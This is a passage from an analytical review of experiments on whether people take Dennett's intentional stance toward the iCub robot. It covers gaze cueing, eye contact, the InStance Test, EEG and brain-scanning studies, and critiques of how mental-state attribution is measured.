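The woman's face had a larger effect than the robot's in the first experiment, but any visible difference between the two photographs could have caused this. Visible differences cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment changing the description of either photograph raised or lowered its cueing effect by about 10 milliseconds. Going by the published statistics, the difference between the two groups in the second experiment has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 17 milliseconds. The published effect size (partial eta squared) is 0.02, but the printed F value of 11.09 implies about 0.20, a stronger effect.

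A third experiment, in which participants reported where the letter was instead of which letter it was, produced the same pattern. Wykowska and colleagues describe an EEG follow-up in which the belief also affected a brain response between 100 and 140 milliseconds, too early for participants to have thought about the instructions and decided to cooperate.

Earlier work by Ristic and Kingstone is consistent with this. They showed people a drawing that could be seen as a car or as a face wearing a hat, and it shifted people's attention only when they believed it was a face.

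Wiese and colleagues conclude that adopting the intentional stance strengthens gaze following. They changed what participants believed the face to be, but did not measure which stance participants took. Instead, they assumed that people take the intentional stance toward a human and are less likely to take it toward a robot or a mannequin. This assumption can be wrong, since Dennett's chess player takes the intentional stance toward an opponent he knows is a computer.

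The Wizard-of-Oz problem arises again when a person controls the robot's eyes, because participants may have been thinking of that person's intentions instead of the robot's. A robot's face can guide attention as strongly as a human one, but only for people who believed that a human controlled it.

People might also give more weight to a human gaze without attributing beliefs or desires to the gazer. In ordinary life, human eyes usually point at something worth seeing and a mannequin's eyes don't, so people could have learned to rely more on a human gaze, just as they rely more on a thermometer they trust. In 2014 Wiese, Wykowska and Müller reported that beliefs about how reliable a gaze is also change how people orient to it. To separate the effect of perceived reliability from that of attributing a mind, researchers could tell one group that a bored person is moving the robot's eyes at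 random and another that a program is aiming them where the letter is most likely to appear.

Some findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that treating a robot socially makes people follow its gaze. Admoni and others reported in 2011 that robot gaze does not reflexively cue human attention. In another experiment, participants chose between two objects by looking at one. An iCub on the screen looked either at the chosen object on 80 per cent of trials or at the other object on 80 per cent. Participants looked back at the robot sooner when it usually looked at the object they had chosen. But in a later gaze-cueing task, the robot's earlier behaviour made little difference to how they responded to its gaze.

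### What the gazer can see and what it wants

On Dennett's account, an observer works out a thing's beliefs partly from what it can perceive. Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a robot should therefore care whether it can see the place it turns toward. Wiese and colleagues cite a study in which Kawai tested this with drawings of faces. The drawn eyes shifted attention only when participants believed the face could see the place where the target might appear, and not when something blocked its view.

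The NAO study applied the same idea to a physical robot by blocking its line of sight. The researchers conclude in the subtitle that robot gaze drives attention "depending on mental state attribution". Unlike the Munich experiments, this one did not need a hidden person. Participants had no reason to think that anyone other than the robot was looking, so the result is more direct evidence of how people treat a machine.

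But the design stance gives the same prediction. A person can understand that a security camera pointed at a wall cannot record what is behind it without thinking that the camera has beliefs. "It can't see the screen" may mean that the robot doesn't know what is on the screen or only that its sensors receive no signal from there. An experiment could separate these two meanings by giving the robot a clear view but a false belief about which screen would show the letter. Only someone who credited the robot with beliefs would then have a reason to discount its gaze.

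Other studies have asked people directly what a gaze means. In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025), participants watched an agent look at an object and judged whether it was asking for help or just inspecting the object. Some participants believed a human was controlling the agent, while others believed it was an AI. When the gaze was ambiguous, those who believed a human was in control were more likely to see it as a request for help.

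This agrees with the Munich result, although it concerns a considered judgement rather than a shift of attention. It doesn't show that people withheld the intentional stance from the AI, because both answers describe the agent in intentional terms. Someone who inspects an object also acts for a reason, to find out about it. Participants may have thought that an AI has goals but seldom asks people for help.

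Following a gaze also differs from using it to predict behaviour, which is the purpose of the intentional stance. *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction* reports six experiments comparing the two. People used cues from humans, humanlike robots and an object that did not look human to work out either where the agent was looking, or what it was looking at or about to do. They worked out what the agent was looking at or about to do faster for humans than for robots. Manzi et al. (2026), in *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, report a similar gap in young children. A child who sees a person look at one of two toys may conclude that the person likes it, but the children did not conclude this about a robot.

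A person may therefore follow iCub's gaze but be slower to ask why it looked there, or never ask. So any gaze-cueing effect is only limited evidence about whether people adopt the intentional stance.

### Eye contact with the physical robot

The experiments with iCub varied the robot's behaviour instead of the instructions. Kompatsiari and colleagues tested whether people follow the robot's gaze more after it has looked them in the eye, as someone does before pointing something out. They chose the positions so that iCub's head moved the same distance to either screen, whether the robot had first met the participant's eyes or looked down.

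In the first experiment, with 33 people analysed, the gaze-cueing effect was 29.5 milliseconds after eye contact. After the robot had looked down, it was 6.2 milliseconds, which did not differ significantly from zero. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.01), with a 95 per cent interval of about 6 to 41 milliseconds.

In the second experiment, the letter appeared where iCub was looking on only a quarter of the trials, so participants did better to attend to the opposite screen. The letter also appeared half a second after the head began to move, instead of a full second, which left people less time to override an automatic response. The results reversed the pattern from the first experiment. Another 33 people showed a cueing effect of 9.2 milliseconds when iCub had looked down, and none after eye contact (−4.7 milliseconds, not significantly different from zero).

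Kompatsiari and colleagues explain both results by strategic control of attention. They propose that a turn of the robot's head automatically draws attention for a short time, and that eye contact, because it is engaging, makes people more likely to control their attention to suit the task. People then follow the gaze for longer when doing so does no harm, and suppress the automatic effect when the gaze would usually mislead them. In the first experiment, the automatic effect after a downward look had presumably faded by the time the letter appeared.

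The two experiments differed in how often the gaze was misleading, how soon the letter appeared and how long the eye contact lasted, so the reversal can't confidently be attributed to any one of these. But the researchers cite an earlier study with the half-second delay in which the gaze was not misleading and cueing occurred both with and without eye contact. This fits their idea that the automatic pull is still present after half a second.

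Participants rated iCub as more engaging when it made eye contact, by 7.1 to 5.8 on a ten-point scale in the first experiment and 6.1 to 5.7 in the second. But those who felt more engaged did not show more cueing. The correlations were small in both experiments, and none was significant. If engagement connects eye contact with attention, these ratings don't seem to capture the relevant aspect of it.

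A simpler explanation is that people watch iCub's face more closely when it looks at them. Marchesi and colleagues mention evidence for this from the same group, who found that people fixated on iCub's face for longer during eye contact. Watching the face closely would help people notice the head turn, and so look the same way in the first experiment and the opposite way in the second. This could therefore explain the reversal too, whatever people think about iCub's mind. Neither experiment measured the stance people took, with the InStance Test or any other method.

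The robot's physical presence may also matter. Marchesi and colleagues report that when the group showed iCub's face on a computer screen, people followed its gaze whether or not it had first looked at them. Eye contact is therefore not always necessary for people to follow a robot's gaze.

Later data from the physical robot also weaken that rule. Besides repeating the film experiments in Singapore, Marchesi and colleagues repeated a gaze-cueing experiment that the group had published in 2022. As in the first experiment of 2018, the robot's gaze did not predict where the letter would appear, and the letter appeared after one second. They analysed 35 people in Singapore together with the 32 from the original Italian experiment. The effects in the last two rows are calculated from the average response times they published.

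| Experiment | Letter appears where iCub looks | Delay | After eye contact | After looking down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2018, first | 50% of trials | 1,000 ms | 29.5 ms | 6.2 ms (not significant) |
| Italy, 2018, second | 25% of trials | 500 ms | −4.7 ms (not significant) | 9.2 ms |
| Italy, 2022 | 50% of trials | 1,000 ms | 14.2 ms | 5.0 ms |
| Singapore, 2024 | 50% of trials | 1,000 ms | 17.0 ms | 10.6 ms |

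Across the two later samples, the effect was again larger with eye contact (about 16 milliseconds) than without it (about 8). The effect without eye contact was now also significant (p = 0.004), so people do follow iCub's gaze after it has looked away from them, but less strongly. The first experiment of 2018 is compatible with this, because its 95 per cent interval for the effect without eye contact ran from −10 to 22 milliseconds. An experiment of that precision would detect a true effect of 8 milliseconds only about one time in six.

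### Repeating the same glance up to 256 times

A gaze-cueing experiment needs many trials, and this may undermine what it is meant to study, because a robot that turns its head left or right every few seconds for half an hour looks very much like a machine. Abubshait and Wykowska examined this problem in *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting*. Their participants completed 96, 176 or 256 trials with iCub, which always made eye contact first, and answered half of the InStance Test before the task and half after it. Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism holds that people have less reason to explain an agent in human terms when they can predict it easily, so the longest session should have reduced mental explanations the most.

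Abubshait and Wykowska scored the test from 0 to 10. The table multiplies their figures by ten to match the usual scale.

| Trials | InStance score before | Change after the task | Gaze-cueing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 42.0 | +5.7 | 7.7 ms |
| 176 | 31.8 | +5.8 | 12.6 ms |
| 256 | 39.8 | +0.8 | 15.3 ms |

Scores rose by about six points after the short and medium sessions and barely changed after the long one, but the cueing effect was larger in the longer sessions. The researchers describe a trade-off in which more trials measure attention better but leave people less inclined to see the robot as intentional.

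The study is too small to establish either trend. A COVID-19 lockdown stopped it at 27 people of a planned 63, and the researchers excluded one as an outlier. With about nine people in each group, the difference in score change between the shortest and longest sessions is less than one standard error, and the difference in cueing is about one and a half standard errors. Abubshait and Wykowska used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with prior expectations, partly to make up for the small sample. But they chose vague expectations, so the results still depend almost entirely on these 26 people. By one of their estimates, the chance of a true difference in score change between the shortest and longest sessions is 30 per cent.

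If the growth in cueing is real, averaging over more trials shouldn't explain it, because that makes an estimate steadier, not larger. People may have become faster with practice at using the robot's head as a cue, or their attention may have wandered later in the session, making it easier for a large movement to capture. Neither explanation requires people to have ascribed more intentions to the robot, and the InStance scores suggest that they didn't.

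The study is still useful because it measured both the InStance score and gaze cueing in the same people. If following iCub's gaze depends on taking the intentional stance, people with higher scores should show more cueing. In the shortest session, a score ten points higher on the InStance Test was associated with about 1.3 milliseconds more cueing, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.5 to 4.0. In the longer sessions, the estimated relationship was slightly negative. None of these estimates is clearly different from zero.

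Even the positive estimate is small, at 1.3 milliseconds of added cueing for every ten points on the InStance score. The largest rise in the film experiments, in Genoa, was about 12 points, which would add about 1.6 milliseconds, too little for any of these experiments to detect. The comparison is rough, since differences between people may not match the effect of changing one person's view. Still, it suggests that a large change in cueing after a shared experience would probably have some cause besides the InStance score.

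### Gaze cueing after a shared experience

Marchesi and colleagues combined the two lines of research in 2025. Participants first shared an experience with iCub in a familiar setting, meant to lead them to adopt the intentional stance. They then did the gaze-cueing task, in which iCub either made eye contact or looked away before turning its head.

The preprint *Adopting the intentional stance interferes with social attention* reports a cueing effect after both mutual and avoided gaze. The researchers suggest that people who had come to see iCub as an intentional agent may have interpreted both as intentional, and therefore as communication. This is a sensible idea about human behaviour, since a guest who avoids the host's eyes and then glances at the clock may be communicating as much as one who catches the host's eye first.

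To support this claim, the researchers would need to show that people who had not shared the experience responded differently. The abstract compares the results with those of previous studies that had not manipulated the stance, not with a control group in the same experiment. It also describes the robot as "perceived as an intentional agent" but reports no InStance scores that would confirm this.

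The contrast with previous studies is weak. According to the abstract, they found a cueing effect only after mutual gaze. That is true of the first 2018 experiment, but in the second the effect appeared only when iCub had looked down, and the earlier study with a half-second delay found it in both conditions. In the combined data from Italy and Singapore, which four of the same researchers had published the year before, participants also followed iCub's gaze after it had avoided their eyes, although nobody had tried to change how they explained its actions. A cueing effect after avoided gaze is therefore not evidence that a shared experience has changed anything.

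Even if the effect after avoided gaze did increase, something other than the intentional stance could have caused it. People who have just spent time with iCub may be more relaxed in front of it, like it better or be used to watching its face. If the study used the same kind of session as the film experiments, iCub's greeting and eye contact in that session may have left participants still feeling engaged during the cueing task, so that a downward look disrupted that feeling less than it would have for someone who had not met iCub.

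The published version is titled *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention When Interacting With a Humanoid Robot*, with "affects" replacing "interferes with". The reported effect appeared in both conditions, so "interferes with" might wrongly suggest that people who adopted the stance followed iCub's gaze less. The phrase makes sense if social attention includes the ability to respond more to a gaze that follows eye contact than to one that doesn't, because adopting the stance would then have blurred a distinction that people normally make. "Affects" is safer because it doesn't imply that anything got worse, but it still makes a causal claim about the stance, which a comparison with earlier experiments cannot support.

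Researchers could test the claim with the materials they already have. Half of the participants would watch films with the human-like iCub and half with the machine-like one, and then everyone would do the same gaze-cueing task. A smaller gap between mutual and avoided gaze in the first group than in the second would support the claim.

Such an experiment would need roughly 105 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the shared experience had removed the gap, and more to detect that it had only narrowed it. This estimate is based on the combined Italian and Singaporean data, in which the gap averaged about 8 milliseconds, with a standard deviation between people of about 20 milliseconds, inferred from the published statistics. Everyone should also take the InStance Test just before the cueing task. If the films narrowed the gap only among people whose scores had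 risen, the intentional stance would be a more plausible cause than familiarity or liking.

### Acting with a robot

Sharing a task with a robot can also change people's sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their actions and the results. Francesca Ciardo and others in the group studied this in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (2020). Participants had to stop a balloon from inflating before it burst, either alone or with Cozmo, a small toy robot that could also stop it. They felt less control over the outcome when they acted with Cozmo, but an air pump in its place did not have this effect. The researchers take the reduced sense of control as a sign that people treated the robot as an intentional agent, since people also feel less control when they act with another person. But Cozmo, unlike an air pump, has a face and moves about,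 and participants rated their own control, not the robot's intentions. They might have felt less control because they couldn't tell when Cozmo would act.

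## Brain activity behind mentalistic and mechanistic answers

In 2020, Wykowska's group reported a difference in brain activity between people who favour mentalistic descriptions of iCub and people who favour mechanistic ones. The difference appeared in recordings made before the participants had judged any stories about the robot.

The group used EEG, which records brain rhythms that researchers sort into frequency bands: theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 12), beta (12 to just under 30) and gamma (faster than beta). Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, is much slower than EEG but far better at showing where in the brain activity occurs.

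Brain scanning has drawn attention to the temporoparietal junction and the default mode network. The temporoparietal junction, above and behind the ear, is often active when people work out what someone else thinks. The default mode network is a set of regions, many of them along the brain's midline, that become more active when people rest and let their minds wander. Many of the same regions are active when people think about themselves and others, so brain activity at rest might reveal something about a person's habits of social thinking.

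### Games in a brain scanner

Brain-scanning studies of how people respond to machines often use simple games, because the experimenter can keep the opponent's moves the same and change only what players believe about it. In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) had people play against a computer, two robots and a human. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the middle of the forehead) and the right temporoparietal junction was higher the more humanlike the opponent was.

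In 2012 Thierry Chaminade and others used rock-paper-scissors in the same way. According to *Going Beyond the "Synthetic Method"*, both regions responded less when people believed their opponent was a robot rather than a human. So did the hypothalamus, which the review links to social reward. The researchers controlled the game itself, so the review attributes the difference to the players' beliefs about their opponent.

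*Robots As Intentional Agents*, a 2017 review, concludes that robots also activate the mentalizing regions, though less than humans do. A weaker response to the robot does not show how much the players thought about its strategy.

Comparing a human opponent with a machine can also mix up what the opponent is made of with whether it is trying to outwit anyone. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* (2020) separated the two by telling people they would play rock-paper-scissors against four opponents: a professional player, a person following a script, a fictional program called AIRPS that could analyse the participant's strategy, and a program following a script. Mentalizing regions were more active when the opponent was playing to win, whether human or computer. Human opponents still produced more activity than computers did, but in a smaller part of the network. This design is closer to Dennett's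 idea, which applies to chess computers as well as to people.

Activity in the mentalizing regions doesn't always rise and fall together. *Causal Analysis of Activity in Social Brain Areas During Human-Agent Conversation* analyses scans of people who talked with either a person or a robotic head, whose side of the conversation that same person secretly controlled. The change of partner had opposite effects on the temporoparietal junction and the superior temporal sulcus, another region involved in social perception. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a 2026 study of 48 people playing rock-paper-scissors, also reports both rises and falls in theory-of-mind regions. In its control task, people just picked one of three geometric figures, which helps separate the effect of playing an opponent from that of making a choice.

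*Believing androids* (Özdem, Wiese and colleagues, 2017) combined brain scanning with gaze cueing. People saw a robot's eyes move toward or away from the place where something was about to appear, and were led to believe that either a human or a program controlled the eyes. A misleading gaze slowed responses and increased brain activity. In the temporoparietal junction on both sides of the brain, the increase was larger when people believed that a human controlled the eyes, but their response times showed no such difference.

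The temporoparietal junction is also active when people shift their attention to an unexpected place, as they must when a gaze misleads them. Participants may have trusted the supposedly human gaze more and so had more to correct when it misled them. If so, the extra activity reflects attention, and participants need not have thought about what the hidden person wanted. But their responses should then have been slower too, which Özdem and colleagues did not find, so neither explanation fits perfectly.

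### Fifty-two people at rest

Bossi, Willemse and colleagues (2020), in *The human brain reveals resting state activity patterns*, studied people's general leanings rather than their beliefs about one particular opponent. They recorded participants' EEG at rest, then gave them the InStance Test, and examined whether the resting EEG differed between people who favoured mentalistic descriptions and those who favoured mechanistic ones. According to IIT's *What is your attitude towards a humanoid robot?*, the researchers asked the 52 participants to relax and let their minds wander.

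In the test itself, participants heard the descriptions instead of reading them. According to Roselli and colleagues, participants held down the space bar while they looked at the pictures and listened to both sentences. A dot then appeared, followed by the slider. Once participants had decided, they released the space bar and reached for the mouse.

Cosmos' *Showing what we think about robots* reports that people who later leaned toward mechanistic descriptions had more beta activity at rest, in certain regions, than those who leaned toward mentalistic ones. Gamma activity during the decisions was higher with mentalistic interpretations.

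The resting activity was recorded before people answered questions about iCub, so answering them cannot have caused the difference in activity. But something else could have caused both the difference and the answers, such as how alert people were or how they felt about sitting in a robotics institute wearing electrodes. A single recording also can't show whether a person's beta activity is a lasting trait or a passing state. Repeating the recording and the test a few weeks later would help settle this.

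The split into two groups is also somewhat artificial, since the first InStance sample had no gap between mechanistic and mentalistic people.

The gamma result is harder to interpret, partly because accounts of it differ. IIT describes a difference between the moments when people settled on one kind of explanation and the moments when they settled on the other, while Cosmos describes a difference between people. Comparing moments within the same person would be more convincing, because it rules out the effects of age, skull thickness and anything else about a person that stays the same from story to story.

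The participants had just heard a sentence such as "iCub wants to draw something". Anyone who chooses that sentence is probably thinking about wanting. Higher gamma activity might reflect the content of the chosen sentence, in which case it would be weak evidence of how the person would have explained the robot's behavior unprompted.

### From a brain rhythm to a mental process

Bossi and colleagues connect gamma activity with theory of mind because other researchers had found more of it when people mentalize. Reasoning backward from a brain signal to a mental process in this way is called reverse inference, and its strength depends on how often the signal appears without the process. Bayes' theorem makes this exact:

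P(mentalizing | signal) = P(signal | mentalizing) × P(mentalizing) / P(signal)

Gamma activity also accompanies perception, attention and memory, all of which people need to judge a picture story, so a rise in it doesn't by itself show that someone is mentalizing. Suppose, hypothetically, that gamma activity rises 80 per cent of the time when people mentalize, and that we think mentalizing is as likely as not before looking at the EEG. If gamma activity also rises 40 per cent of the time when people don't mentalize, seeing a rise increases the probability of mentalizing from 50 to 67 per cent. If it rises only 5 per cent of the time when they don't, the probability increases to 94 per cent. The true case is probably closer to the first example.

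Interpreting the beta result takes more steps of inference. Roselli and colleagues explain that the group chose beta because earlier work had correlated it with activity in regions of the default mode network. That network has been linked to social thinking, which might affect how someone explains a robot's behavior. Each step is plausible, but beta activity also varies with alertness and with getting ready to move, so more beta doesn't necessarily mean a more active default mode network.

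Scalp EEG cannot show the default mode network directly. The skull blurs the signal, each electrode picks up activity from many parts of the brain, and some of the network's main regions lie deep between the hemispheres. Many different patterns of brain activity could produce the same pattern on the scalp. Bossi and colleagues write only of a pattern "similar to" that of the default mode network. Recording EEG and fMRI at the same time, in people who then take the InStance Test, would show whether the beta difference is accompanied by a difference in the network.

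Cosmos reports more beta activity at rest in people who don't attribute beliefs to robots, which is the opposite of what one might expect if resting beta is a sign of social thinking. Perhaps people who think a great deal about human minds are quicker to notice that a robot is different. But the result gives little support to the social-thinking account, because the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain by saying that people who think about minds more also see them in robots.

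In the group's later study of psychotherapists and roboticists, Roselli and colleagues expected more beta activity in the therapists, the reverse of the direction reported for the 2020 study, but found no difference. They point out that Bossi and colleagues tested the general population, not experts. That may explain why the results differ, but the beta finding still has not been replicated.

In *Theta synchronization as a neural marker of flexible (re-)use of socio-cognitive mechanisms*, Parenti, Navare and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed recordings from Bossi and colleagues and from Roselli and colleagues. They found that theta rhythms at the front of the head and over the parietal region were more closely synchronized in people with higher InStance scores. They suggest that this synchronization marks when people flexibly use mental processes developed for dealing with one another to deal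 with robots.

Theta is no more specific than gamma, however. Hoffmann and Liepelt, in *Theta-Oscillations in Cognitive Control and Social Cognition*, write that it coordinates working memory and conflict monitoring as well as the inference of intentions. High scorers may simply have felt more conflict when choosing between two sentences. The theta result also does not independently confirm that people's leanings show up in their EEG, because the data came from the same participants as before. With several frequency bands, many electrodes and recordings from both rest and task, researchers can look for differences in many places, and some will appear by chance.

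Independent work makes the general idea more credible. In *Resting-state EEG microstates predict mentalizing ability*, Carbone, Lo Presti and colleagues (2024) studied microstates, patterns of voltage across the scalp that stay stable for a fraction of a second. They found that microstates at rest predicted how well people judged mental states from photographs of eyes. The paper was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the results were known, which leaves less room for picking out a chance result. But skill at reading eyes is different from a tendency to explain robots' behavior in mental terms, and the first InStance sample showed no detectable link between the two.

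### Muscles and gamma activity

Muscles also produce electrical activity, much of it in the gamma range. Tension in the forehead, jaw or neck can easily mask the faint gamma signal from the brain. Recordings from volunteers whose muscles were temporarily paralysed suggest that muscle produces much of the signal that scalp electrodes pick up above about 20 cycles per second, which includes the upper part of the beta band. Tiny eye movements also produce short bursts of electrical activity.

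If everyone tensed their muscles equally, the effect would cancel out in the comparison. But people may smile at the idea that iCub was trying to cheat, or frown at a puzzling sentence, and either could raise gamma activity for only one kind of answer.

Roselli and colleagues removed some of the contamination by discarding stretches of recording with visible muscle noise. They then used independent component analysis, which splits a recording into separate sources so that researchers can drop those that look like eye movements or other interference. They dropped an average of 32.8 components per person from 64-electrode recordings, or roughly half, because they judged that these did not come from the brain. This cleaning was careful, but any muscle activity that resembles a brain signal will remain. Simultaneous recordings from electrodes on the face and neck would show whether muscle tension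 differed between mentalistic and mechanistic answers.

### Predicting one person's leaning

According to IIT's account, the resting pattern "predicts people's bias" toward iCub. In statistics, "predicts" can simply mean that an earlier measurement is related to a later one. Readers are more likely to think that someone could record a stranger's EEG and tell how that person will explain a robot's behavior, which requires a much larger difference between the groups.

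If beta power is normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation, and the averages are d standard deviations apart, a researcher who assigns each person to the group with the closer average will classify a proportion Φ(d/2) of people correctly, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Gap between the group averages (d) | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.56 | 61% |
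| 1.0 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 84% |
| 2.56 | 90% |

If 52 people formed two equal groups, a gap of about 0.56 standard deviations between the group averages would be just large enough to reach significance in a simple comparison. A significant result could therefore mean identifying a person's group correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. 90% accuracy would require a gap more than four times as large.

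Combining several electrodes or frequencies might do better, but a rule fitted to 52 people will also reflect chance features of that group. Researchers have to test such a rule on people whose data were not used to choose the electrodes, frequencies or cut-off. Bossi and colleagues write in their abstract that beta activity "differentiated" the two kinds of people, but the abstract includes no success rate for individuals.

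Roselli and colleagues imagine robots that will one day receive such signals and adapt to their users, behaving more socially with some and more mechanically with others. For now, asking users a few questions would be much easier. The revised InStance Test has only 12 stories and needs no electrodes. EEG could hardly do better than the test, because researchers would judge it by how well it predicts the test's results.

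Tom Ziemke, who had worked with Thellman on the Swedish comparison of a human and a robot, wrote a commentary accompanying the study by Bossi and colleagues. According to Cosmos, Ziemke thinks that social robots and automated vehicles are often easy to interpret in terms of humanlike mental states, but sees a risk of "overly anthropomorphic attributions". He also notes that researchers have studied such attributions to animals far more than their role in dealing with robots, and hopes that work like this will help designers manage people's expectations.

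The worry that people attribute too much to robots is reasonable, but brain recordings can do little to address it. Testing whether someone does this requires comparing what the person expects with what the robot does. For example, someone who believes that iCub understood a girl's wish may wrongly expect it to hand her the ball. EEG cannot show that the expectation is wrong, though it might help find the people most likely to make this mistake if it could classify individuals reliably.

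### Playing Chicken with iCub

A later experiment, published by Marwen Belkaid and others in the group in 2021, measured brain activity while people interacted with the robot. Forty people sat opposite iCub and played Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and each must either yield or continue. A player does best by continuing while the other yields, but if neither yields, they crash. The best move therefore depends on what the opponent is about to do, which gives players a good reason to think about iCub's intentions.

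In *Mutual gaze with a robot influences social decision-making* (Kompatsiari, 2022), participants had to look at iCub before each move, and it either met their eyes or looked away. It made eye contact on 70 per cent of the rounds for some participants and looked away on 70 per cent for the others. Its gaze was unrelated to its moves, so watching its eyes could not help anyone win.

People took longer to decide when iCub had looked at them. To find out why, the researchers used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, here for yielding and for keeping going. A person may be slow because the evidence builds up slowly, because the thresholds are far apart, or because seeing and pressing take longer. If the build-up starts halfway between the thresholds and the noise is set to 1, then

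average decision time = (a / 2v) × tanh(av / 2)

where a is the distance between the thresholds and v is the speed at which evidence builds up. With v = 1, widening the thresholds from 1.5 to 1.7 lengthens the average decision from 0.48 to 0.59 seconds. Belkaid and colleagues found that the delay after eye contact came from a higher threshold, meaning that people waited for more evidence before they committed themselves.

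Alpha rhythms were also more synchronized during eye contact. Researchers often interpret stronger alpha as a sign that the brain is suppressing something irrelevant, and Kompatsiari suggests that participants had to suppress the robot's distracting gaze. Neuroscience News' *When Humans Play in Competition With a Humanoid Robot*, which reprints IIT's press release, gives this explanation and also suggests that eye contact made people reason more about iCub's choices.

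Only the second of these would involve the intentional stance, and the results do not show which is correct. A higher threshold fits extra reasoning quite well, since someone weighing up what iCub might do will be slower to decide. It also fits the ordinary caution of feeling watched. Simple distraction would more naturally slow the build-up of evidence, so the model gives some reason to think that people became more careful rather than just looking at the robot's eyes for too long.

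The alpha result is also inconclusive. *Robot's Social Gaze Affects Conflict Resolution but not Conflict Adaptations* describes another EEG study by Kompatsiari and colleagues, in which iCub made or avoided eye contact before a gaze-cueing task. Its alpha results suggested that people suppressed irrelevant information less after eye contact. The two findings can be reconciled, because people may have been ignoring the robot's eyes in one task and attending to them in the other. But if both more and less suppression can count as a response to social gaze, alpha activity alone is weak evidence of how people regard the robot.

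Wykowska told the World Economic Forum (2021) that the question was whether a robot's gaze would evoke brain mechanisms very similar to those evoked by another human's gaze. Participants played only against iCub, so the experiment could not compare it with a human or with something that has no face. In the press release, Wykowska gives the example of a poker player who finds it harder to decide while a robot is looking. A camera that swivelled toward the table might unsettle the player just as much, even if the player didn't think the camera wanted anything. The press release goes further, saying that the robot's gaze "hijacks" the brain's social mechanisms.

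The experiment shows that iCub's eyes affect people even when people gain nothing by attending to them, and that they influence a deliberate choice as well as the quick shifts of attention in gaze cueing. Another iCub study, by Schellen and others in the group, is consistent with this. People gave the robot honest or deceptive feedback, and they deceived it less often after a round in which it had responded by looking at them.

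Researchers could learn more about the beliefs players ascribe to iCub from their moves than from their response times. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (2026) describes artificial opponents that each reason to a fixed depth. An opponent at the lowest level does not consider what the player is thinking, one at the next level responds as if the player were at the lowest, and so on. If iCub played this way, people who considered what the robot expected of them would adjust their moves when its depth of reasoning changed. Researchers could then compare these adjustments with those the same people make against a human who plays identically, and test whether eye contact affects them.

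## Does the test measure Dennett's intentional stance?

Most of the evidence about iCub depends on the InStance Test. Researchers used it to compare roboticists with therapists, to measure the effect of watching films with the robot, and to sort people into groups for the studies of pupil size and brain rhythms. If a high score means something other than taking the intentional stance, those findings aren't about the intentional stance either.

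In 2019 Schellen and Wykowska called the lack of a reliable way to tell when people adopt the stance a major obstacle for the field. One earlier team had asked people which of Dennett's stances they had taken toward a remote-controlled chair, a method that relies on introspection and some grasp of Dennett's terms. The InStance Test requires neither, but Schellen and Wykowska concede that its pictures show only one kind of robot and that participants judge depicted behaviour instead of reacting to a robot in front of them. They hoped for a more implicit measure, based on response times or brain activity. Wykowska's group later recorded response times, pupil responses and EEG, but mostly while people judged the same stories, so any fault in the test's sentences affects those results as well.

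Other researchers have also had difficulty measuring whether people attribute mental states to robots. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 empirical studies. People generally ascribed mental states most readily to humans, then to robots, then to computers, though socially interactive behaviour seemed to alter this pattern. The review also found that what people reported about robots sometimes conflicted with what their behaviour or brain activity suggested. Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for valid and reliable self-report measures of mental state attribution to humanoid robots, and only 11 of the 501 papers they examined qualified for their review. They concluded that the field still had no standard instrument.

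Four objections bear on whether the InStance Test measures what Dennett described.

### Playing along with the story

Thellman and Ziemke distinguish four questions that robot researchers often confuse. The card story, in which iCub leans toward an opponent's hand, illustrates the differences.

| Question | Applied to the card story |
|---|---|
| Reality question | Does iCub want to win? |
| Belief question | Does the participant think that iCub really wants to win? |
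| Attribution question | Which mental states does the participant ascribe to iCub to explain why it leaned over? |
| Intentional stance question | Does ascribing those states help anyone predict what iCub will do? |

People can explain the behavior of a character or robot by mental states without believing that it has a mind. People who watch Donald Duck chase Chip and Dale for stealing his popcorn explain the chase by his anger, though they know that none of the three has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke also cite evidence that someone who has just described a robot in mental terms may deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind. Their distinction leads to an argument against the test.

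1. Moving the slider toward "iCub was trying to cheat" shows that a participant finds this the more plausible of two descriptions.
2. A participant may prefer it because it makes a better story, without explaining the robot's behaviour by a desire and without believing that the robot has one.
3. Therefore the answer settles neither the attribution question nor the belief question.

This is a real possibility, because a story about a robot cheating at cards is more interesting than one about a robot wobbling. Páez (2020), in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, repeats a related criticism of self-reports, that participants may infer the mental states from the questions instead of reporting what they perceived. People might also err in the other direction. Datteri imagines a participant who wants to choose the mentalistic sentence but fears that the experimenter will laugh at them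 for being naive.

The best reply is that Dennett's stance doesn't require anyone to believe that the mental states are real. Marchesi and colleagues likewise suggest that people may treat robots only as if they had mental states. In 1971 Dennett wrote that the choice between calling a computer's states beliefs or something more cautious "makes no difference to the nature of the calculation". A chess player who says "it wants my queen" and one who says "it has a queen-capturing goal, whatever that amounts to" will both protect the queen. So although the test doesn't show whether people believe the robot's mental states are real, a measure of the stance doesn't have to.

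Datteri (2025) makes this reply harder to accept by defining attribution as belief. On that definition, attributing a desire to iCub means believing that iCub has it, so a person who only treats the robot as if it had desires has attributed nothing. A preprint of the same paper, *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024), argues that attribution cannot consist in uttering a sentence, because it would then last only as long as the person was talking. The preprint also rules out other behaviour, such as a certain response time, because attribution can occur without it.

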